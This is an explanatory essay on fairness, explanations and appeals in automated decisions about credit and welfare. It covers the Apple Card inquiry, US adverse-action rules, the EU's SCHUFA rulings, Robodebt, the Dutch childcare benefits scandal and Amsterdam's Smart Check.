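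The choices were also hypothetical. The appeals had no cost, delay or stated chance of success, and people could not reject both systems. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and did not represent all American job seekers. Someone who likes the idea of appealing may still never do it, as in Indianapolis, where far more homeowners wanted to appeal than did.

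People placed a low value on audits, but that isn't evidence that audits protect them less than appeals do. In the earlier example, Marlow's appeals corrected only three of the 60 wrongful refusals in group B. If an audit found a fault in the model and the lender fixed it, people who would never have appealed could benefit too. Each person might still prefer an appeal, because she could use it herself.

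### How people judge a process that allows appeals

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues asked a similar question about loans in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). Their 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had refused a loan for a home or a holiday. The researchers varied whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases where the software's confidence was low, and whether Kim could appeal.

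In one kind of appeal, Kim could object and send more information, but the same system would decide again, with the same employee if there was one. In the other, a different person would make a fresh decision using only the information Kim had already given. Both made the process seem fairer by about the same amount. Joan needs a person who will look at new evidence, which neither appeal quite offers.

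Most of the improvement came from a question about whether the decision could be corrected. Participants had just read that Kim could appeal, so part of the effect may show only that they understood the story. Even with an appeal, they didn't think Kim had much say. When Yurrita and colleagues asked whether Kim had a voice in the process, the average answer on a scale from −3 to 3 was −1.84 without an appeal and −0.81 or −0.65 with one. Answers about Kim's influence over the result also remained negative.

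Having an employee check uncertain cases did not change how fair the process seemed, whereas human involvement had one of the largest effects on job seekers' choices. Wang and colleagues suggest this is partly because their question specified who decides, not who supervises. Participants in their study also compared two systems side by side, which makes differences easier to notice.

A later experiment gives some support to the idea that the person's role matters. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city's system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a person and an AI system together would be more capable and better intentioned than the AI alone. However, this study was about a city's enforcement, not a bank, so the setting could also explain the different result.

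Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. That would favor a quick review by an ordinary loan officer over a slow one by a senior manager, provided the officer had the authority and information to change the decision.

### Whether appeals make people accept unfair systems

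If people value an appeal regardless of how many mistakes a system makes, a deployer could offer one instead of fixing the system. In the hiring experiment, offering an appeal with no stated success rate changed people's choices more than half as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent did. An employer could add an appeal form to its website much more easily than it could reduce wrongful rejections by that much.

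Older research gives some reason to worry that a useless appeal could leave applicants feeling that the company had treated them fairly. The psychologist Robert Folger found in 1977 that people felt less injustice when they had a chance to speak, even if it did not improve their outcome. In a 1990 study by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, people thought a decision was fairer when they had a say, even if they spoke too late to affect it.

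But people are not always reassured. Participants in the loan study did not think an appeal gave Kim real influence. In Indianapolis, fewer than one homeowner in five agreed that assessments and appeals were free of racial discrimination, although all could appeal. The hiring study found that 7.8 per cent of people doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but still intended to apply to employers that used it, which would reflect their need for a job rather than acceptance of the system.

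Appeals could also protect a bad rule by satisfying the people best able to fight it. In Cook County, businesses and wealthier homeowners won most of the reductions. They may have less reason to campaign for accurate assessments once their own bills have fallen, although the county's figures do not measure this. Successful appeals also don't necessarily change the rule. Australia's government kept demanding welfare repayments under its Robodebt scheme after people had won appeals against the scheme's method.

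Making it hard for a deployer to get credit for an appeals process that does not work would be better than abolishing appeals, which would take away a remedy from people with good cases and leave the rule unchanged. The deployer could publish the number of refusals, appeals and reversals in each group, along with the results of reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. An applicant who learned that reviewers had reversed three of the last 600 refusals they looked at would have much less reason to feel reassured than one who learned only that she could appeal.

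## Credit decisions: the Apple Card inquiry and European credit scores

In August 2019, Apple launched a credit card with the bank Goldman Sachs, which decided who could have the card and how much they could borrow. On 7 November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where most property that spouses acquire legally belongs to both. A co-founder of Apple replied that the bank had also offered him much better terms than his wife, although they shared accounts and held their assets jointly.

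The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the Apple Card and found no unlawful discrimination, but it did find faults in the bank's customer service and transparency (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021).

### What the bank told its customers

Apple advertised that people could apply on their phones and start using the card "in minutes", but a customer with a surprisingly low limit could learn very little about why. The agent who dealt with the entrepreneur could not explain the algorithm or the difference between the two limits. American law required the bank to explain refusals but not the amount or terms of the credit it granted, so a woman who got a card with a low limit had no right to the bank's reasons.

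She also had to wait six months before she could appeal her credit terms. Within days of the complaints, the bank reviewed both wives' files again, raised their limits to match their husbands', and abolished the waiting period. The Department took this as proof that the bank could have reviewed terms faster from the start. It thought the bank had rushed to meet launch deadlines and had not prepared for results that might surprise people.

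The Department does not explain why the second reviews ended in higher limits. Either the bank made exceptions to its policy for two couples with a large audience, or the first limits did not follow the policy and other customers might have had the same mistake in their files. Without the reason, other customers could not tell whether to ask for the same increase.

### What the regulator compared

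The Department looked for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is the intentional use of sex or another protected characteristic in a decision. Disparate impact arises when a policy that looks neutral has unequal results for a protected group. Investigators read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who had applied between the card's launch and the first complaints.

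The investigators used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much difference one characteristic makes when others are held equal. They concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. This is good evidence that the bank did not treat women worse because of their sex, but weaker evidence that its rules did not disadvantage them, as an invented example shows.

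Suppose a bank gives a credit limit of $10,000 to anyone with a mortgage in their own name and $4,000 to everyone else. Among its married applicants, 70 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women have such a mortgage. The average limit is then $8,200 for men and $6,400 for women. A regression that controls for mortgages will show no difference by sex, because the whole gap comes from the mortgage rule. In general, an analyst who controls for more of a model's own inputs is less likely to find a gap.

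The Department did not publish average credit limits, regression results or a list of the characteristics it held equal, so outsiders cannot tell how far this applies to the Apple Card. It does acknowledge in its report that income, assets and credit history often reflect past discrimination, so a lender can obey the law and still pass on the effects of that discrimination.

The people who complained were also unusual in that most had good access to credit elsewhere. They complained because earlier applications had led them to expect better terms. The Department warned against treating its findings about them as evidence that access to credit is equal.

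### What a statement of values would have added

At the Department's request, the bank explained its decision about each person who had complained to the Department. It could name the factors every time, such as missed payments, income or existing debt, but the complainants had not received these explanations.

Many complaints came from couples who believed that shared finances entitled them to equal terms. The Department found that these spouses typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a credit line while the other had a single card. Lenders treat a record of managing several kinds of debt as a sign that someone will manage new debt well.

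The application form invited people to include income from someone else, such as a spouse, but the bank judged each applicant's borrowing record separately. It also did not allow authorised users, people whom an account holder permits to use the card. Couples often share a card this way, and the second person needs no credit check. With the Apple Card, each spouse had to apply alone, so differences in their credit files led to different spending limits.

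These were value-laden choices, and the bank could have published them when it launched the card. A statement like the record Calder kept for its car loans might have contained this passage:

> We judge your borrowing record by the loans and cards in your own name. If your mortgage is only in your spouse's name, your share of the payments will not raise your limit. You cannot add your spouse to your account. We expect these rules to give low limits to some people who handle money well but have borrowed little in their own names.

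A wife who read this would have known that her limit probably depended more on whose name was on the mortgage than on a rule about women. She could then have objected to the policy itself, asking why a woman who has paid half a mortgage for ten years should count as inexperienced. The bank might have answered that it could not verify who had paid, or that a person who isn't liable for a debt has less reason to pay it on time. She could have disputed either answer, which she could not do if told only that "the algorithm decided".

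The statement would not have replaced the regulator's analysis, because a bank that secretly penalised women could publish the same paragraph.

American law already offers these couples a partial remedy. Under § 1002.6(b)(6) of Regulation B, the federal rule on equal credit opportunity, a lender that considers credit history must, on request, consider a spouse's account if the applicant can show that it reflects her own creditworthiness. The lender must also consider information suggesting that her own credit history is misleading. A woman who could prove that she paid half the mortgage would have a good case, but she would first have to know that the rule exists. The rule would help Joan less, because her problem is her short time in a job and her credit history may be accurate.

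### What changed for later applicants

In June 2020, the bank and Apple introduced Path to Apple Card, a programme that invites some refused applicants to follow a list of steps, such as paying down card debt or settling overdue bills. The bank approves those who complete the steps. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled, nearly 5,000 had received a card, and almost a third of participants were on track for approval within weeks.

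The promise makes the programme more useful than an ordinary explanation, because a refused applicant who is told to reduce her balances usually has no assurance that the lender will then accept her. But the programme only helps people meet the bank's criteria, not challenge them. A new page on the Apple Card website is similarly limited. It lists the data the bank considers, including credit reports and disposable income, and suggests how to improve the chance of approval, but doesn't explain why the bank weighs these data as it does.

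The bank had also tried judging people with little or no credit history by their record of buying Apple devices. It offered some of those it was about to refuse the option of sharing that record, and approved some of them for up to $2,500. It ended the trial after deciding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate. That is a sensible test if accuracy is the only goal, but a bank that also wanted to widen access would need to know how many of these customers repaid, and the Department does not give that figure.

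### The reasons an American lender must give

People who are refused credit have stronger rights than people who get a lower credit limit than they wanted. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law from the 1970s, requires lenders to state their principal reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B.

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, Calder would have 30 days from receiving Joan's completed application to tell her its decision. If it turned her down, it would have to give specific reasons or tell her that she could ask for them within 60 days. It couldn't just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

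The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered. If a scoring system made the decision, every reason must be something the system scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If Joan passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then refused her, the reasons would have to come from the officer's assessment. If her score was neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and an officer then refused her, the reasons would have to come from both the scoring system and the officer's assessment.

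A lender that relied on a credit score must separately disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. According to the commentary, this disclosure does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. For example, a credit bureau may have lowered an applicant's score because she had many cards, while the lender refused her because of her income.

### How a lender picks the reasons

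A score can depend on dozens of factors, so the lender needs a method for deciding which ones mattered most. The commentary lets the lender compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among either people who only just passed or all applicants. The factors on which she falls furthest below the chosen average become the reasons the lender gives.

Suppose Calder used a simple points system and Joan's results were as follows.

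| Factor | Joan's points | Average among people who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 10 | 22 | 20 |
| Card balances | 30 | 35 | 43 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 33 | 36 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, Joan falls short by 12 points on her job, 5 on her balances and 8 on her credit history. Compared with all applicants, she falls short by 10, 13 and 11. If Calder's letters list the two largest shortfalls as reasons, the first method gives "time in current job" and "length of credit history", while the second gives "card balances" and "length of credit history". Both letters would be lawful and true, but Joan would learn only from the first that her job had counted against her, and that is the only reason her work contract addresses.

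Complex models make the choice harder because the effect of one fact can depend on another. Many lenders use models that add together the results of hundreds of small decision trees. In such a model, a short time in a job may count much more heavily against someone with high card balances. A common solution uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group.

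If Calder switched to a model of this kind, it might compare Joan, who scores 81, with a reference applicant who scores 88 and differs from her only in job tenure and card balances. Giving the reference applicant Joan's tenure lowers his score to 85, giving him her balances instead lowers it to 86, and giving him both lowers it to 81. Tenure therefore lowers the score by 3 points if the analyst changes it first and by 5 if the analyst changes it second (86 − 81). Its Shapley value is the average, 4 points. Balances lower the score by 2 points if changed first and by 4 if changed second, so their Shapley value is 3. The two values add up to the full gap of 7 points, and the letter lists tenure first because its value is larger.

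The calculation treats both factors fairly, but its result still depends on the reference applicant. Researchers continue to propose other methods, including the one in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026). Regulation B allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either of the two it describes. That standard is hard to apply because those two methods can produce different results.

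According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB once warned lenders using complex models that they could not excuse a failure to comply by arguing that the technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The agency published a circular on the subject in 2022, but its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The duty remains because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

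### Why true reasons may not justify the rule

Accurate reasons matter partly because lenders could otherwise hide discrimination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a lender free to name any plausible factor could refuse someone because of her race and cite her income instead.

But the law requires lenders only to disclose why they refused credit, not to show that the reasons were good. The commentary gives the example of "age of automobile". A lender must disclose this if it was the real reason, even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan, and the lender doesn't have to explain the connection. It also doesn't have to say in which direction a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

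Joan's letter could therefore meet every requirement without mentioning that Calder set its threshold at its own break-even point. Calder is free to disclose this, but it has no legal reason to.

Accurate letters can also hide the kind of double standard that Popoola and Sheppard looked for, in which a model judges similar men and women by different facts. They note that American law forbids this even if the lender approves both groups at the same rate. To find the double standard, someone would have to compare letters, or the model's reasoning, across many similar people.

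### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

For almost 50 years, the "effects test" in Regulation B put pressure on lenders to justify their rules. Under the test, a neutral practice that harmed a protected group more than others could be illegal even if the lender intended no harm. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that no less harmful practice could reasonably meet equally well.

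Suppose women who apply to Calder are more likely than men to have recently become self-employed. Under the effects test, Calder might have had to explain why it could not accept signed work contracts as evidence of income. Value transparency is meant to answer such questions about rejected alternatives. But under the effects test, applicants could raise this question only where a rule disadvantaged a protected group. The newly self-employed are not a protected group, so Joan could have raised it only by showing that the rule disadvantaged women.

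The CFPB proposed removing the test in November 2025 and adopted the change on 22 April 2026. In the summary of *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. A neutral criterion now breaks Regulation B only if a lender designs or applies it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people on that basis, and Calder's managers had no such intention.

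The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, opposes the change. Its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted the effects test, and that several later Congresses amended the Act without objecting to the test. The CFPB replies that the Act's wording matters more than how long people have relied on a particular reading.

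The same rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, which used to cover acts and practices as well as statements. The ban now covers only statements, including images, that a lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. If Marlow's branch staff sent people in group B to a distant office without saying why, the old ban might have covered it, but the new one probably would not.

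According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, the CFPB expected lenders' costs to fall but had no data to estimate by how much. The CFPB thought some consumers might benefit from lower prices or faster applications, but acknowledged that others might face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and remains in force while courts consider challenges to it. Fair housing groups and two firms that analyse lending models sued in Washington in May, but according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule. The parties will file arguments until 12 January 2027, and the loser will probably appeal. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed a second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration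 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC's lawyers are among those representing them.

Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court has accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans tied to a home. Some states also allow them for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. New York's Department of Financial Services has reminded lenders that state law may cover unequal effects, so the department could still run the analysis it ran on the Apple Card. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that fourteen state attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending.

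The Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender that measures how its decisions affect each group may feel pressure to adjust the results by group. But it could also respond as Calder might, by accepting better evidence from everyone.

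An applicant outside those states who is refused an ordinary personal loan still has a right to accurate reasons, because the CFPB left the notice requirements unchanged. But if those reasons reveal a pointless rule that mostly hurts women, she will have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the Act before she can use them to argue disparate impact under it.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

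In Europe, the argument has been about who makes the credit decision. Banks often buy a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments. The bureau can say it only supplied a number, and the bank can say it doesn't know how the bureau calculated it.

A lender refused a loan to a person known in court papers as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

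The EU's Court of Justice rejected that defence in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

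The judges worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's final step counted as the decision. A refused applicant could not get an explanation from the bureau, because it would not have made the decision, or from the bank, which usually lacked the information. Treating the score as a decision makes the bureau, which understands the calculation, responsible for explaining it.

The test is easy to apply to a bank that refuses 98 of every 100 people with a low score, but much harder to apply to one that refuses 55 of them after looking at their income and savings. Two people with the same SCHUFA score could therefore have different rights against SCHUFA, depending on how their banks used the score. Neither is likely to know how often their bank departs from it.

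The judgment also fits awkwardly with appeals. SCHUFA has the model and the data behind a score, so its staff could remove a debt wrongly listed under an applicant's name, but they can't approve a loan. A bank's loan officer can read a work contract and approve the loan, but may not know what lowered the score. If Joan lived in Germany, she might need SCHUFA to explain the score and the bank to reconsider the refusal.

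The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive is due to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated means to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the directive lets the consumer ask the lender for a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender conducts the review and can change the result.

### What a credit bureau must explain

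The Court addressed what explanations must contain in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had rated CK's finances as too weak. Austrian authorities ordered the bureau to provide meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, and years of litigation followed over whether it had done so.

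The Court held that a person in CK's position is entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not use either one. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

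That would be a counterfactual explanation, which would not help Joan judge the rule itself. The Court was concerned with how a company uses a person's data to get a result, although the words "procedure and principles" might suggest something broader. A company can describe that use fully without defending its target or the weight it gives to wrongful refusals.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company that considers information secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides what she can see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The Houston teachers would have benefited from such a procedure. However, an applicant must start a dispute before a regulator or court will weigh these interests.

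### SCHUFA's simpler score

In 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new score that people can calculate themselves. It runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve criteria, including past payment problems, the age of a person's oldest bank contract and oldest credit card, their time at their current address, and the number of instalment loans they took out in the past year. SCHUFA shows each person how many points they received for each criterion.

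This is a large improvement on a secret formula. Someone who sees that she lost points for a recent loan she never took out can ask SCHUFA to correct the error. She can also see how many points she would lose by making a planned change, such as moving house. American refusal letters give at most a few factors, usually without numbers. Lenders are moving to the new score gradually, though, so the score a person sees may not yet be the one her bank used.

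The points still only describe the rule. They show that a recent move lowers the score, but a person who moved to take a better job may want to know why it should. SCHUFA can answer that people who have moved recently default more often. This statistical reason leaves open whether the gain in accuracy is worth the harm to reliable people who move, and whether SCHUFA considered leaving the criterion out. Choosing twelve criteria was also a value judgment, because a longer list might predict default slightly better but would be harder to check.

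The new score also can't account for facts that SCHUFA does not collect, such as income and employment. Neither Joan's four months in her job nor her eighteen months of contracted work would affect it. She would have to show the contract to the lender.

The score also doesn't come with a threshold, because each lender sets its own. Suppose moving house lowers a score by 40 points and a lender requires 700. A person with 720 points who moves drops to 680, and the lender refuses her. She could use SCHUFA's table to understand the 40-point drop, but only the lender could tell her that it requires 700 points.

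Suppose that 10,000 people a year fall below that lender's threshold only because they have moved, and that 95 per cent of them would repay. If the lender needs a repayment rate of 97 per cent to break even, it will refuse them all, including 9,500 reliable payers. Each could check her points and find no mistake. To publish an estimate of the 9,500, someone would have to combine SCHUFA's data with the lender's threshold and repayment records, and neither judgment requires the two companies to do that.

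## Welfare decisions: Robodebt, Dutch childcare benefits and Amsterdam's Smart Check

People who depend on welfare payments cannot apply elsewhere, as a refused borrower can. If the government's system makes a mistake, they may lose money they need for rent or get a bill for money they have already spent. In Australia and the Netherlands, such mistakes lasted for years even though people could appeal. Amsterdam later tried to do better by carefully testing its own system for bias, but still failed to gain the support of the people it planned to score.

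### How Robodebt produced false debts

Many Australians who work part-time or casually while receiving welfare payments have to report their income every fortnight, because it can reduce that fortnight's payment. In 2015 the government began a scheme, later called Robodebt, to find recipients who had reported too little. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, by the judge Kyrou (2024), describes the method. Officials took the total income that an employer had reported to the tax office, divided it evenly across the fortnights it covered, and treated the average as the person's true income for each fortnight.

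Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$150 that a person earns in that fortnight. Mia, an invented casual worker at a beach resort, earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and doesn't claim the benefit. In the other 13 she has no shifts, claims A$500 each time and correctly reports that she earned nothing. The resort reports one total for the year, A$26,000. Averaging then gives:

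income per fortnight = 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000

benefit due per fortnight = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$75

supposed overpayment = 13 × (500 − 75) = A$5,525

The department also assumed that overpayments were the recipient's fault and added a 10 per cent "recovery fee", which would bring Mia's bill to A$6,077.50, although she owes nothing. The average would have been accurate if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, but the method failed for people whose hours changed.

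Before Robodebt, officials also compared tax and welfare records, but they treated a mismatch as a reason to look further. A compliance officer reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt, the department sent the recipient an income figure, and she had to disprove it. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, so Mia might have needed five-year-old payslips. If she didn't reply, or officials found her explanation unsatisfactory, the department could deduct the money from later benefits, take her tax refund or send debt collectors.

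A formal fairness report could easily have missed all this, because men and women might have received false debts at the same rate.

In December 2014, before the scheme started, the department's lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation and that officials needed to use the income a person actually received each fortnight. The government went ahead without changing the law. If it had published that advice, or just stated that it would assume steady earnings, Mia would have known what to challenge.

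### Why the tribunal's rulings changed nothing

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could make a fresh decision. Its first tier heard welfare cases in private, with only the recipient present, and did not publish its decisions. The losing side could ask for another review at the second tier, where both sides had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decisions.

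In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the first tier, set aside a debt because averaged tax data could not prove that anyone had been overpaid. He had asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions skipped two of his questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful.

He was not the only one to question averaging. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 the first tier made 431 decisions that questioned it as proof of a debt and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances, so the tribunal doubted the method in roughly four out of five of these cases. But the decisions resolved only the individual cases, and the department kept using averaging for everyone else on the grounds that not all tribunal members rejected it.

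Anyone who beat the department at the first tier had no reason to appeal, so only the department could take the question to the tier that published its decisions, and it never did. Its lawyers reviewed the adverse decisions and found no legal error to challenge. In May 2018 someone recommended against one challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. In later cases, the department also failed to tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling, although its duties as a government litigant required it to, so other members could decide the same question without knowing his answer.

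The rulings also failed to reach the people inside the department who needed them. The manager of its appeals branch told the later inquiry that, with a staff of 400, she could not have read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per employee. Even if reading them all was unrealistic, staff could have recorded the reason for each loss, and a tally would have shown that averaging was a recurring one. The department's most senior official never learned of the adverse decisions, although the law required whoever held that post to take account of relevant ones.

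Robodebt wrongly took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. That is about 880 people for every decision that cast doubt on the scheme. People who never appealed had as good a case as those who appealed and won.

### The Royal Commission and compensation

In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. The scheme ended in June 2020. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal", according to SBS, a national broadcaster. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, recommended raising welfare payments instead of creating a compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex.

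She also examined how the department had treated the tribunal's decisions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that she found the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and had avoided publicity by not appealing them. In its response, the Australian Government accepted that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court found it unlawful, and it accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

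Parliament replaced the tribunal in 2024. According to Kyrou, the new tribunal's president must publish any decision that involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for policy, and must report recurring problems to ministers. The president can send an important case to a senior panel, whose decisions most other members must consider in similar cases. The tribunal can also force a department to attend a hearing. The reforms also revived the Administrative Review Council, a watchdog for government decision-making that lost its funding in 2015–16, as Robodebt was starting.

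Kyrou would like to think that a tribunal with these powers would have acted by March 2017. That seems plausible, although someone would still have had to notice that hundreds of separate cases shared one fault. He also concedes that the department could have avoided a panel decision by offering to settle. But settling every such case quietly would have been much harder, because the president would still have had to report the pattern.

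Compensation has taken much longer than the refunds. In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts and to provide A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The people affected reopened that settlement in September 2024, after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which makes the average A$3,800 each. The law firm running the scheme expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. Claimants who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eleven years after Carney's ruling.

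### The Dutch all-or-nothing rule

The trouble with Dutch childcare benefits began with a rule that officials could have applied without a computer. The government paid the benefit in advance, and parents later had to show what they had spent. Under the "all or nothing" approach, a parent who could not justify part of a claim might have to repay the whole benefit.

Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit pays 90 per cent of that, and the mother can document only €9,950. If the tax authority, which ran the benefit, reduced it in proportion, she would be entitled to €8,955 and would repay €45. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she would repay the full €9,000, 200 times as much.

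In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, some people had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and officials branded them fraudsters, because they had not signed a document or had sent in a form late, DutchNews.nl (2025) reports. In DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, said it was wildly disproportionate to demand €10,000 from a parent who could not justify a claim for €10, and that the law did not require the tax authority to do so.

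### Eight years of appeals

Parents could take the tax authority to court, and their cases could reach the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. The Council upheld the all-or-nothing approach from 2011 until October 2019, as Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire* reports. The judges treated full repayment as required by law, so a mother who admitted that she was missing a receipt for €50 could not win by arguing that a €9,000 bill would ruin her. She could appeal on the grounds that the data were wrong or the rule had been misapplied, but not on the grounds that her circumstances had been ignored or the rule itself was unjustifiable.

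Unlike the Australian appeals, these reached a court that could change the rule. But each time the highest court upheld a full repayment, officials and lower judges had more reason to consider the question closed, so an unsuccessful appeal could make the next parent's position worse.

In October 2019 the Council of State changed its position and held that the tax authority must observe proportionality when it sets and recovers the benefit, as Aarrass, Eleveld and colleagues explain in *De ontwikkeling van het evenredigheidsbeginsel in Nederland sinds de toeslagenaffaire*. The burden on the parent must be reasonable in relation to the authority's aim. Judges could have applied this test years earlier. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reported that the ruling affected hundreds of cases still before the courts.

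A parliamentary inquiry's December 2020 report, *Unprecedented injustice*, criticised judges as well as officials. According to DutchNews.nl (2020), the inquiry found that judges had failed to protect individual citizens by focusing entirely on rules that may not have been in line with the law. Van Ettekoven (2021), president of the administrative division of the highest administrative court, replied in a law journal that it was highly unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge the court's legal work.

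The court then reviewed its own rulings and, in November 2021, published *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* ("Lessons from the childcare benefit cases"). In a letter to parliament, published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, it concluded that it could and should have changed its strict approach earlier. It also apologised to parents. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) reports that a further inquiry found the court had continued to approve the approach even after its disastrous consequences were known.

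### The risk-selection model

The tax authority also used a risk-detection algorithm to decide whom to suspect. Bouwmeester (2023) estimates that the authority wrongly treated 26,000 benefit recipients as deliberate fraudsters under the policy built on this algorithm. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives a higher count of nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Amnesty International (2023) calls the algorithm discriminatory and considers it one cause of the scandal. According to a student thesis by van der Graaf, Amnesty found that the system filtered people by factors such as non-Dutch nationality and low income.

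The model affected which families came under suspicion, while the repayment rule determined how much they owed for a mistake. Suppose officials check 1,000 families and find that 100 are missing a €50 receipt. Of those 100, 80 might have a migration background under a biased model and 40 under a fairer one. In both cases, the all-or-nothing rule would lead officials to demand €900,000 from these families instead of €4,500. Even a model with a perfect fairness score would have spread the financial harm more evenly without reducing the total.

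Proportionate repayment alone would not have been enough either. Migrant parents would have received smaller bills, but officials would still have singled them out for checks, and no parent could have discovered this from her own file.

The scandal led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021. Ministers later proposed a law that would stop officials from automatically penalising honest mistakes in benefit claims. That would make the rule less severe, but somebody would still have to test how officials choose whom to check.

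### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own system for welfare applications in 2019, the year the national algorithm came to light. Caseworkers read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. By replacing the caseworkers' first review with a model called Smart Check, the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications with real errors and reduce bias. One internal document projected that the system would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

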